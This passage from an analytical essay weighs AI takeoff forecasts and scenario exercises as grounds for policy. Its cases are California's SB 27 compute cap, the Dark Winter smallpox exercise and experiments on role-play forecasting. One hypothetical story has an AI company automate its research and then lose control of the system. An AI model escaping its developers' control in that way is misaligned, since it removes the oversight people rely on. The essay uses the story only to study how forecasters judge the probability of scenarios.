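Their second main worry is that the bill will do too little and take effect too late. Most California laws take effect in the January after they pass. Moses explains that a faster start requires a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, or another route such as the budget. Legislators begin serious work on 4 January 2027, 87 days before the cap is due to start. If SB 27 passed in 2027 by the ordinary route, it would take effect in January 2028, after all the forecasters' median dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

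Companies could also understate how much research they do. The cap counts operations, and each company may choose its own way of measuring them. Suppose 40 per cent of a company's useful computing work is research and 60 per cent serves customers. If its method counts twice as many operations for the same customer work, the reported research share falls to 40 ÷ (40 + 120), or 25 per cent. Larsen and Dean concluded that the basic version of their auditing scheme would not withstand determined cheating, although they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

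SB 27 would impose the limits 18 months before it requires independent checks of the reports, and the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime. Lifland's November proposal put verified reports first, because a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored computing power. The bill reverses that order, presumably because its supporters think there is no time to build the auditing system first.

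The bill also has gaps in whom it covers. The $1 billion threshold counts only research on AI models above 10²⁵ operations, so a company might escape the cap by shifting spending to smaller models. Start-ups could use a large company's newest AI models for research without waiting, and that company might then obtain the results. Lifland and colleagues also think the waiting period is somewhat vaguely defined and the civil penalties may be too weak.

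### What could justify a number

There is little agreement on how to fill in the blanks, even among the AI Futures Project's own proposals. Its figure for the cap was 5 per cent in August and 15 per cent in November, and an illustration in Larsen and Dean's announcement used 20 per cent. Suggestions for the waiting period range from 14 days to nine months.

A legislator who wanted to delay takeoff by a year could copy the 15 per cent cap, because that figure corresponds to a delay of about a year in the model. This would use the model to make a prediction, so the modelled relationship between the cap and the delay would have to be accurate. The legislator would also have to show that a year is the right goal, which is a judgement about risks and benefits, and that companies couldn't evade the cap, which the bill's own supporters doubt. As with Hodges's example of the arms treaty, a precise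 figure from a model could hide the real grounds for the choice. If legislators reach 15 per cent by bargaining, they should say so, because later legislators will find an admitted compromise easier to revise than a supposed scientific result.

Another approach is to start with a cautious number, but people disagree about what caution requires. Someone who fears an uncontrolled takeoff would set a lower cap and a longer wait than someone who fears losing useful research. Measurements can narrow the disagreement. If verified reports showed that companies spent 50 to 65 per cent of their computing power on research, a cap of 45 per cent would have a predictable effect on that share, and officials could learn whether companies comply before tightening it. The waiting period could be based on how long safety tests take to find serious faults. Neither method requires an estimate of when superintelligence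 will arrive. An unvalidated model could still help rule numbers out, for example by showing that a 14-day wait cannot produce a year's delay under any reasonable assumption.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a separate package, introduced on the same day as SB 27, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium sets the percentage to zero, but its supporters still have to justify that figure and say what evidence would end the moratorium.

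Legislators could instead let an agency change the numbers as evidence arrives. California law already allows for technical thresholds going out of date. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* describes a duty to advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. SB 27 would go further by letting the Office of Emergency Services adjust the limits itself.

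The agency would learn from the monthly reports how companies use their computing power and how much faster staff believe they work, but it could not observe how much delay the law had caused. If quarterly reviews began in July 2027, the agency would complete five of them before independent checks of the reports began. Staff surveys are a weak basis for a legal limit because they have shown much larger speedups than experiments, and controlled trials would be better evidence. The agency could announce in advance which results would lead it to tighten or loosen the limits, so that neither companies nor campaigners could argue for a change after every report.

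SB 27 mostly takes this third route, but it still needs a starting number. As introduced, the bill doesn't specify the cap's percentage or the length of the waiting period, or explain how legislators should choose them. No committee has considered it. If both chambers pass it, it will go to the new governor, Xavier Becerra, whom Adler has urged to make it a priority.

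## Dark Winter: a smallpox exercise and the vaccination programme that followed

Nobody yet knows what SB 27, or any other rule that an AI exercise might support, will achieve, so this section looks at an older case. In June 2001 current and former American officials simulated a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. Eighteen months later the US government announced a plan to vaccinate millions of people against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. The exercise, the scientific dispute over its assumptions and the outcome of the plan are all documented.

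### How the exercise went

Like RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, Dark Winter had officials around a table, a scripted epidemic and no opposing player. Four organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, ran it over two days at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the exercise was meant to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in a biological attack.

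Twelve players acted as the National Security Council. Former Senator Sam Nunn played the President, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The organisers' page, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, also lists journalists from NBC, CBS, the BBC and the *New York Times*, who questioned the President at a mock press conference.

*Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), the exercise's script, sets three meetings in December 2002. On 9 December the players learn that Oklahoma City has 20 confirmed cases of smallpox and that Georgia and Pennsylvania have suspected cases. Attackers have infected 3,000 people at shopping malls, but the players don't know this yet. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine for about 280 million people. It has ordered another 40 million, but none is due until 2004. By 15 December there are 2,000 cases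 and 300 deaths. By 22 December there are 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine has run out.

The players could do little to change this. At the first meeting they chose to vaccinate mainly patients' contacts and essential staff, and to reserve a supply for the military. Their briefing estimated that such a policy would leave 8.9 million doses, before counting new contacts and newly affected states. At the second meeting they heard that only 1.25 million remained, because political pressure had since led to much wider vaccination. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a summary of the organisers' paper, reports that the players' decisions influenced the later scenario. But *Unprepared*, Lakoff's study of how governments plan for health emergencies, concludes that no decision could have averted disaster.

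The organisers' seven lessons therefore differ in value. One is that a lack of vaccine severely limited the players' options, but the script had fixed the supply. Another is that leaders know little about biological attacks, which the organisers learned from watching the players, some of whom favoured quarantining whole areas before they understood what that would involve. State and federal interests also clashed, and Keating warned that governors would not let the council turn their states into "leper colonies".

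### Ten infections per patient

At the third meeting, the players saw a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February. The slide carried a note that the numbers were "highly speculative". The projection depends heavily on the assumption that each patient infects ten others. The table compares it with a projection that assumes three infections per patient and starts from the same 3,000 people.

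| Generation of cases | At 10 infections per patient | At 3 infections per patient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Second | 30,000 | 9,000 | 3.3 |
| Third | 300,000 | 27,000 | 11 |
| Fourth | 3,000,000 | 81,000 | 37 |

A roughly threefold difference in the number of people each patient infects becomes a 37-fold difference in cases after three rounds of infection. In the projection a third of patients die, so deaths change in the same proportion. At three infections per patient, the fourth generation would include about 27,000 deaths instead of a million.

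The projection also assumed that the response would fail. According to CIDRAP News, the health experts in the exercise told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic. The figure of 3 million cases was for the worst scenario, in which no more vaccine arrived and the authorities could not carry out broad containment measures. Yet the players also heard in the same briefing that 12 million new doses a month were due from the second half of January, before the date given for the fourth generation of cases.

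Isolating patients would have made as much difference as a lower infection rate. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, estimate that only about 24 per cent of infections occur before the rash appears on the patient who passes them on. If every patient were perfectly isolated once the rash appeared, each would infect 2.4 people instead of ten, and the fourth generation would have about 40,000 cases. Isolation would not be perfect in a real epidemic, but it is also unrealistic to assume that nobody would avoid people with smallpox.

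### What past outbreaks showed

J. Michael Lane, a former director of the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), made both objections in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He said patients rarely infected more than two or three people, because they usually felt too ill to leave their beds by the time they were contagious. He also called the exercise's assumption about isolation "totally unrealistic".

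A few months after the exercise, *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) presented a model, developed largely at the CDC, that used an infection rate of three. Meltzer and colleagues considered even this well above the historical average. They also found that the infection rate mattered more than any other mathematical variable. With ten people infected at the start and no response, raising the rate from 1.5 to 3 increased the number of cases after a year from 224,000 to 774 billion, more than a hundred times the world's population. The total is impossibly high because the model assumes an unlimited supply of people who can be infected, a simplification that Meltzer and colleagues acknowledge.

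*Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) later reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median was two infections per initial patient, and more than two-thirds of the outbreaks had three or fewer. However, the number ranged up to 38, and the median was 12 in outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals.

These outbreaks don't show that three was the right number for Dark Winter, because many people in those countries had been vaccinated as children and health officials were isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. Most of the estimates Nishiura and colleagues collected for a population with no immunity and no response lie between 3.5 and 6.9, with upper limits of 10 or 11. Dark Winter's designers assumed a fifth of Americans were still immune. If people mixed at random, this would reduce the top of that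 range, 6.9, to about 5.5, and the fourth generation would have about half a million cases.

A rate of ten was therefore possible for the first patients, especially if they infected a hospital before anyone recognised the disease. It was much less plausible for three rounds in a row, when the whole country knew about the epidemic. Lane's estimate of two or three better fits an outbreak that officials are already fighting.

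The designers examined 34 European outbreaks but did not choose ten as the most likely figure. According to Lakoff, they took a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model because its rate would produce a cascading crisis. O'Toole and colleagues wrote that their assumptions about the attack and its spread "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". The Center for Health Security now describes the inputs as fictional and the exercise as a teaching resource. This is a good defence of Dark Winter as training, much like the one that the designers of Intelligence Rising offer for their steep technology tree, but it does not support quoting the million deaths as an estimate of what an attack would do.

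### From the exercise to the stockpile

Besides training people, the designers hoped "to catalyze actions that would improve prevention and response strategies" (quoted in Lakoff). They later briefed officials including Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress, and several players testified at congressional hearings. One committee chairman watched a video of the simulated outbreak and asked staff how the country had finally got it under control. They replied that it had not. The script's writers had chosen to end the exercise with the outbreak still uncontrolled.

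The briefings and the testimony are well documented. A stronger claim about the exercise's influence appears in Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, where Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby moved in 2003. The article reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of a briefing that O'Toole and others gave Cheney in September 2001. Its only evidence that the briefing caused the purchase is the order of events.

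The vaccination programme also had other causes. The attacks of September 11 killed almost 3,000 people, and letters containing anthrax followed within weeks. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean policy, treats these as the two events that put biological terrorism at the top of the US agenda. Pitt Med itself says that most people who heard about Dark Winter before September 11 were not terribly alarmed, and that Cheney asked for the briefing after the attacks.

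The government had also started buying vaccine before the exercise, since the script mentions the CDC's contract for 40 million doses. Donald Henderson, the founder of the Johns Hopkins centre, and his colleagues had recommended that quantity. By March 2002 the contracted quantity had risen to 209 million, and the country later held 300 million doses, enough for everyone. Dark Winter may well have helped officials see why they needed more, once the attacks had made them willing to listen. The record doesn't show whether they would have bought less without the exercise.

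### The plan to vaccinate before an attack

On 13 December 2002 the government announced a programme to vaccinate people in advance. HealthDay's *Panel* (2003) reports that vaccination was compulsory for about 500,000 military personnel and voluntary for several million medical and emergency workers. Scientific American reports that the voluntary plan aimed to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases.

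Dark Winter is less closely linked to the vaccination plan than to the stockpile. According to the same magazine article, mock scenarios and mathematical models formed part of the plan's basis, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had referred to Dark Winter a number of times. This shows that a senior official used the exercise in argument, but not that its projection determined how many people the government wanted to vaccinate. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an official review, concludes that the decision makes sense only in the context of the 2001 attacks.

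Few people volunteered. Lane had suggested vaccinating a core group of about 40,000 emergency workers, and Scientific American reported that the number actually vaccinated was closer to that than to the planned 10.5 million. The Institute of Medicine found that health workers had weighed a known and considerable risk from the vaccine against a benefit that nobody could estimate while there was no smallpox.

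In August 2003 a panel of the institute advised against offering the vaccine indiscriminately to the general public, saying this would not meet the standards of medical ethics. Its final review, in March 2005, stopped short of calling the programme a failure. But the panel's chairman, Brian Strom, said the programme had eroded the credibility of federal health officials and left it unclear how well prepared the country was (HealthDay, 2005).

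The evidence against the designers' assumption that each infected person would infect ten others comes from past outbreaks. The low turnout for vaccination and the absence of an attack don't show that the figure was wrong, because both would have been just as likely if smallpox did spread that fast.

### Which decision needed the higher figure

There is a case for holding more vaccine even if the infection rate is much lower. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that an attack infecting 100 people would lead to about 4,200 cases at three infections per patient, if officials combined vaccination with the isolation of patients. Responses to past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 doses per case, which gives about 9 million doses for 4,200 cases. A more cautious estimate, using the 95th percentile of doses per case, was 29 million, more than twice what the country had in 2001.

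If the attack infected 3,000 people, as in Dark Winter, the same model would produce 30 times as many cases, and the median estimate would rise to about 270 million doses. This extrapolates far beyond the small outbreaks that the ratio comes from, but it suggests that an official who rejected the rate of ten could still have wanted a dose for nearly every American. Stored vaccine also exposes nobody to side effects, and doctors can use it after an attack because it still works if given within a few days of exposure.

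Vaccinating people in advance harms some of them even if no attack ever comes, so the decision depends much more on how bad an attack would be. In Dark Winter, 12 million doses caused 200 deaths. At that rate, which is probably too pessimistic, vaccinating 10.5 million people would kill 175. Suppose it would also prevent a tenth of the deaths in an attack (an invented figure). If an attack would otherwise kill a million people, vaccination would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of an attack were above about 0.2 per cent. If an attack would otherwise kill 27,000, the chance would have to be above 6.5 per cent. A safer vaccine would lower both thresholds, but the second would still be 37 times the first. In 1999 Henderson had called the likelihood of an attack small.

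Lane's smaller plan is easier to defend because smallpox spread fastest in hospitals, so vaccinating the staff who would treat the first patients could be worthwhile even if the average patient infected only two or three people. Some modellers wanted to go further. Scientific American reported on a model whose results supported mass vaccination after an attack. In the model, vaccinating part of the population beforehand also reduced total deaths. By 2008, Nishiura and colleagues found that modellers agreed in their published work that governments should not vaccinate whole populations before an attack, but still gave different advice about what to do after one.

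## Experiments on whether role-play and scenarios improve forecasts

Researchers have tested role-play and scenarios on disputes and political questions whose outcomes they could check. Dark Winter can't be scored as a forecast in this way, because no smallpox attack followed. Role-play predicted decisions better than most people expected, as long as the players took opposing sides and dealt with each other directly. Scenarios have a more mixed record, and in one study they made political experts' probability estimates less accurate.

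### Students against game theorists

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a role-play at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its new competitors would behave. Its executives played the competitors' managers, but they ignored the results because these were so unlike what the executives believed about the market. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

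Kesten Green compared role-play with two other methods on six real conflicts, most of them disguised. Groups of role-players, nearly all of them students, each read a role and then a description of the dispute. They negotiated for up to about an hour, then chose the closest match to their decision from a list. Other students read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely without role-playing, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Green also emailed 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 21 of them sent predictions. The role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the other students 28 per cent. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

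Some critics suggested that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for these three and for five of the original six.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
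|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives argue over building new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
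| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. Green also took the most common decision among the role-playing groups, which was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, against three for the game theorists. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students, managers and other people interested in conflicts had expected game theorists to do best, with 50 per cent correct.

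### How much eight conflicts can establish

Eight conflicts are enough to suggest that role-play forecasts better than the alternatives, but too few to show how reliable it is. Seven successes out of eight are compatible with a long-run success rate from just under half to nearly 100 per cent. In the telephone takeover, the correct decision was the most common one, but only four of the ten groups chose it.

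Green dropped one of the original conflicts, between a drug company's directors and the users of one of its drugs. Game theorists had forecast it better than role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. J. Scott Armstrong, who had devised several of the role-plays, left it out of a 2002 commentary on Green's results because nobody had played the drug's users. The reason is sensible, but he gave it after the results were known. Including the conflict raises the game theorists' average to 37 per cent and the role-players' to 63, so the main finding still holds.

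The comparison is also a fairer test of game theorists than of game theory. The experts spent about 40 minutes on each conflict without pay, and Green found no evidence that they had built formal models. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that other features of the design had favoured the experts.

A more serious problem is that researchers compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended. A planner in a live crisis can't be sure that the list includes the actual outcome. If such lists omitted it in a fifth of cases, a method that scored 62 per cent in Green's experiments would score about 50 per cent. Someone who knows the outcome may also include details in the description that hint at it. All three groups of forecasters worked from the same material, so this would not easily explain the role-players' lead, but it could make every method look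 more accurate than it would be in use. Green recommends testing role-play on conflicts that are still unresolved.

Independent replications are also hard to find. In the first study, 119 of the 158 role-play predictions came from earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, and in 2005 Green could find no comparable research by anyone else.

### Why the players have to interact

Thinking about an opponent's position seems to work less well for forecasting than arguing with someone who holds it. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and other students to consider how each party to nine conflicts would see the situation before predicting its decision. This did not improve their accuracy, but groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. ACCA's *A matter of perspective* describes 25 experiments by another team with 2,816 Americans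 and Israelis. Imagining the world through other people's eyes did not help participants predict those people's thoughts and preferences, and seemed to make them less accurate.

Green reports in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that 106 forecasts by experts were little better than 169 by novices, and that neither group did much better than guessing. The experts' high-confidence forecasts were less accurate (28 per cent) than their low-confidence ones (41 per cent), according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an INFORMS press release about the research.

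Green argues that role-play produces more accurate forecasts because it is more realistic. A negotiator's decision depends on offers, threats and insults that the other side has not yet made, and a person thinking alone has to imagine all of them. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate the cause.

Nobody plays China in RAND's Day After AGI exercises, so a participant who says how China would react is doing what Green and Armstrong call role thinking. Their results give little reason to trust the answer, however senior the participant. The exercises are better suited to forecasting what American officials would recommend, because the players argue with one another as heads of departments. The most similar of Green's cases involved a steel company, where ten managers on one committee had to agree on an investment. Ten of the 17 groups made the same decision as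 the real committee.

### From pay disputes to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising has opposing players negotiate, the feature that worked for Green, but a game has five to seven turns, while Green's players made one joint decision. If players had a 62 per cent chance of matching reality at each of five successive decisions, they would match it at all five only about 9 per cent of the time. Organisers could reduce the error by having ten groups make the first decision, taking the most common answer, and starting ten new groups from that answer.

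Green's exercises also needed no referee, because when the nurses and managers agreed on a pay rise, that agreement was the outcome. In an AI game, a referee has to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or a new AI model is safe, and an experiment on bargaining provides no evidence that those decisions will be right.

Players in Green's conflicts could draw on what they already knew about pay, pride and compromise. A race to build superintelligence has no precedent, so players have to guess what the technology can do and what losing would mean. Of the eight conflicts, the dispute between Iraq and Syria is the most like an AI arms race, and nine out of ten student groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. This is some evidence that players needn't resemble the leaders they represent to predict their decisions. However, students who simply preferred peace would have made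 the same prediction. Researchers would have to test such players on crises that ended in war to find out whether they can predict one.

Role-play is therefore a promising way to forecast how identifiable parties will settle a dispute that is already under way. SB 27 would be a good test. Ten groups could play the legislators, companies and campaigners who will negotiate over the numbers left blank in the bill, and the legislature's decision would show whether the groups' forecasts were right. Green estimated that ten role-plays cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description. There is no comparable evidence that role-play helps forecast things that aren't settled by negotiation, such as when AI will be able to automate research.

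### Stories that raise probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop (results summarised in Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average. They also gave more weight to events that did not happen.

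The second finding depends partly on luck, because the experts would have looked more accurate if Canada had broken up. The first finding does not depend on luck, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so a total of 158 per cent is wrong whatever happens.

Tetlock thinks this happens because vivid details make it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. An expert might start by giving each of five outcomes a 20 per cent chance, then read a persuasive story about each and raise all five to 32 per cent. Each increase may seem modest, but the total is now 160 per cent. Dividing every figure by 1.6 would restore the total to 100 per cent but undo everything the expert had learnt from the stories. A better remedy is to ask which outcomes have become less likely.

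The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were the most prone to the error when the scenarios concerned their own specialism. Foxes are usually better forecasters than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, but hedgehogs were less prone to this error because they tend to dismiss odd possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently.

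Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already shown that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In experiments published in 1983, most participants thought that a woman described as a former student activist was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is an error, called the *conjunction fallacy*, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Another of their experiments found the same error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times the first's, although the event it judged was a special case of the first group's. Each group judged only one event,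 so this result isn't open to the objection that participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist.

In one possible story, an AI company automates its coding and then its research, a rival steals the resulting system, the government drops its safety rules to keep up, and the company loses control. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 33 per cent. Leaving out the theft would raise this to 41 per cent, but the story might then seem less likely, because readers would no longer see why the government dropped its rules. The company could also lose control in other ways, so the ending is more likely than the whole story, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the ending because the story is improbable.

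### When scenarios help

A large forecasting tournament produced a more favourable result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to imagine more possibilities and use decision trees. Over the following months, the scenario group forecast world events more accurately than the untrained group, but less accurately than the probability group.

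Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training slightly improved forecasts by people working alone. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Training improved the average score for forecasts made in a question's last week from 0.31 to 0.29, but made no difference to forecasts made midway through the question's life. For a single yes-or-no question, the last-week improvement is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 61 to 62 per cent.

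Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. The tournament's training warned people not to overpredict change and not to let the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent, the mistake Tetlock's experts made. Its questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as news arrived. Mellers and colleagues did not test the warnings separately from the imagining, so their results don't show which part helped. Neither study supports raising one's probability for the ending of a detailed story about AI after reading it, without checking the alternatives.

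Scenario planners often claim a different benefit, that their method makes people consider a wider range of futures. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested one step of a common method on 264 people recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of the forces affecting Covid deaths and British house prices, then gave a high and a low future value for each. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones.

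For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged about £76,000 when the instructions asked for probable values, £91,000 for plausible ones and £193,000 for surprising ones. For Covid, the range was also wider for surprising values, but there was no clear difference between probable and plausible ones. Organisers who ask for "plausible" AI futures to stretch people's thinking may therefore get roughly what participants already consider probable. More complicated diagrams had no effect.

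Earlier studies asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the true value, and took wider ranges as a sign that they felt less certain. To learn whether a scenario exercise corrects overconfidence, researchers also have to count how often the true values fall inside the ranges. A person whose ranges contain the true value only half the time should widen them. But ranges can also be too wide to be useful, like a forecast that house prices will be between nothing and £10 million. Tetlock's experts had the opposite problem to overconfidence after their exercise, because they took too many possibilities too seriously.

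Writing a scenario is of little use for prediction unless the forecaster also assigns probabilities to the alternatives and makes sure they add up to 100%. Scenarios are more useful for finding possibilities that a forecast has left out.

### Measuring preparation

An exercise can prepare people without predicting anything, but showing that it prepared them takes different evidence from showing that it predicted well. Contact Energy's role-play seems to have been a good forecast but poor preparation, since the executives didn't act on it. A very unlikely scenario could be a poor forecast but good preparation if it led a ministry to fix a real weakness.

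AI scenarios seem to change what people think and do. Some readers of AI 2027 reported saving less, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more worried about war. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this was due to the exercise rather than the news or the sort of person who takes part. Researchers including Tetlock (2025) have studied how beliefs change in debates about AI risk, and organisers could study their own exercises with a randomised trial. Half the participants would read a vivid scenario, and the other half a plain list of the same facts and arguments. Everyone would then give probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. If the scenario group's totals were higher than the other group's, the storytelling would be the cause.

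Such a trial would need more people than most organisers reach. If individual estimates of the probability of a catastrophe typically differed by 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 250 people in each half of the trial to have a good chance of detecting an average shift of five points. Intelligence Rising has had roughly that many players in total.

Participants' later actions would be a better measure of preparation than changes in their beliefs. The organisers of sessions like RAND's European ones could offer the exercise to a randomly chosen half of a group of agencies, give the rest a written briefing, and check a year later how many in each half had assessed their exposure to cyberattack. They could also stage an unannounced drill and time how long each agency took to respond.

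## What the cases share, and when an exploration is used as a prediction

An exercise that predicts badly can still be useful, as long as no decision depends on its predictions. Six of the seven cases are models or exercises that nobody could adequately test against the events they described. The seventh, SB 27, is a rule whose numbers could come from such a model.

| Case | Main assumption | Form of result | Stated purpose | Policy use | Does that use need an accurate result? |
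|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Racing pays, and companies outrun slow governments | Recurring patterns in 43 games | Teaching and exploring futures | Urging officials to coordinate; advice on regulation and nationalisation | No, to raise the question; yes, to show that the advice would work |
| Day After AGI | The scripted crisis happens | What players say they would need | Preparedness | Lists of capabilities and plans to fund | No, for cheap precautions; yes, for costly ones |
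| Language models playing states | AI players choose as leaders or AI advisers would | Rates of escalation | Understanding how AI models act in a crisis | Rules on testing AI advisers; forecasts of rivals | No, for testing rules; yes, for forecasts |
| AI 2027 | AI speeds up AI research | A story and a spread of dates | Predictive accuracy | Warning officials and the public | No, to warn; yes, to time an expensive measure |
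| AI Futures Model | AI's research taste improves at a guessed rate | Dates and delays, often given as medians | Forecasting and comparing rules | Arguments about waiting periods and a compute cap | No, to show that 14 days is too short; yes, to choose a cap |
| SB 27 | Companies in a hurry neglect safety | Two limits with blank numbers | Keeping safety in step with innovation | The rule itself | Only if a modelled delay fills the blanks |
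| Dark Winter | Each patient infects ten others | 3 million cases and 1 million deaths | Training and prompting action | Arguments for a stockpile and for vaccination before an attack | Hardly, for the stockpile; yes, for vaccination |

Most of the answers in the last column are split because the same result can support one decision and be useless for another. The validity of the AI Futures Model can therefore be judged only for a specific decision. AI 2027 is unusual in that it states that it aims for accuracy, so readers who treated it as a forecast were not misusing it. In the other cases, people usually presented the result as an exploration, and it was later used as a prediction.

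### How an "if" turns into a number

The condition attached to a result is easily lost. Gould and Bostock wrote that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days in one particular model, but their title leaves out the model.

People who repeat a forecast may drop its range and keep only the median, or whichever figure is easiest to remember. A planner who hears only the Swift Centre panel's median delay will not learn that a few of the delays were very long. With AI 2027, the year in the title overshadowed even the medians. When one of its writers explained in the comments on an AI Futures Project post that their medians had been later than 2027, a reader replied that the number "for better or worse has become your claim to fame".

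People can also start to treat agreement among players as evidence about the world. For example, a website summarised RAND's pandemic exercises as showing that containing advanced AI is probably infeasible.

In the last step, a result becomes a number in a rule. Larsen and Dean came closest when they attached a rough estimate of a year's delay to a cap of 15 per cent, but no legislature has yet adopted that figure. Dario Amodei had already proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days when Gould and Bostock modelled it, SB 27's numbers are still blank, and no record shows that Dark Winter's projection determined how many people the US government planned to vaccinate.

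This can all happen without anyone being dishonest. A title has to be short, a table has room for one figure, and a law that requires "a suitable percentage" cannot be enforced. But once people have begun to argue over a number, it is hard to remove from the debate. Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz describe an example from economics in *When All Models Are Wrong* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2014). Kenneth Rogoff and Carmen Reinhart had identified public debt above 90 per cent of national income as unsafe, and supporters of austerity took up the figure. Other researchers later found a coding error in the work, but the correction did not end the dispute.

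### A test for telling the two uses apart

To test whether a proposal treats a model's result as a prediction, an analyst can double the result, halve it, and then change the model's structure (which things affect which), checking each time whether the same rule still looks best. If it always does, the model is serving as an exploration, and the case for the rule rests on other grounds. If the number in the rule changes with the result, the use is predictive and needs validation.

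Larsen and Dean's cap fails the test if a legislator adopts it to gain a year. Their example company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. Suppose, as a simplification, that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. A 15 per cent cap would then roughly halve that speed, causing a year's delay if a little over 11 months of research at full speed remained. The table shows which cap would be needed for a year's delay if the model's estimate were wrong.

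| True delay from a 15 per cent cap | Cap needed for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 6 months (half the estimate) | About 6.5 per cent |
| 12 months (the estimate) | 15 per cent |
| 24 months (double the estimate) | About 27 per cent |

The right cap varies about fourfold, so a legislator who writes 15 per cent into the law for this reason is relying on the model's accuracy. The claim that Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short to gain a year comes from the same model but passes. Doubling Gould and Bostock's 37 days gives 74, still far less than a year. The conclusion also holds under most changes to the model's structure, because the maximum delay depends only on the length of the wait and how much faster research becomes.

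Doubling every estimate cannot change a ranking, so the test must also change the model's structure. If the modelled delays for the compute cap and the 90-day wait both double, the cap still ranks above the wait, but the order could reverse if companies switched to research that needs less computing power. In a wargame, changing the structure means changing the set-up. The AI Futures Project's two games had different governments as the cautious one and ended in opposite ways, so a recommendation based on only one of them fails the test.

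A factor of two is also only a minimum, and the test should use the modellers' own range where that is wider. AI 2027's takeoff forecast, for example, gave a range of 2.3 to 380 years of human work for a single step.

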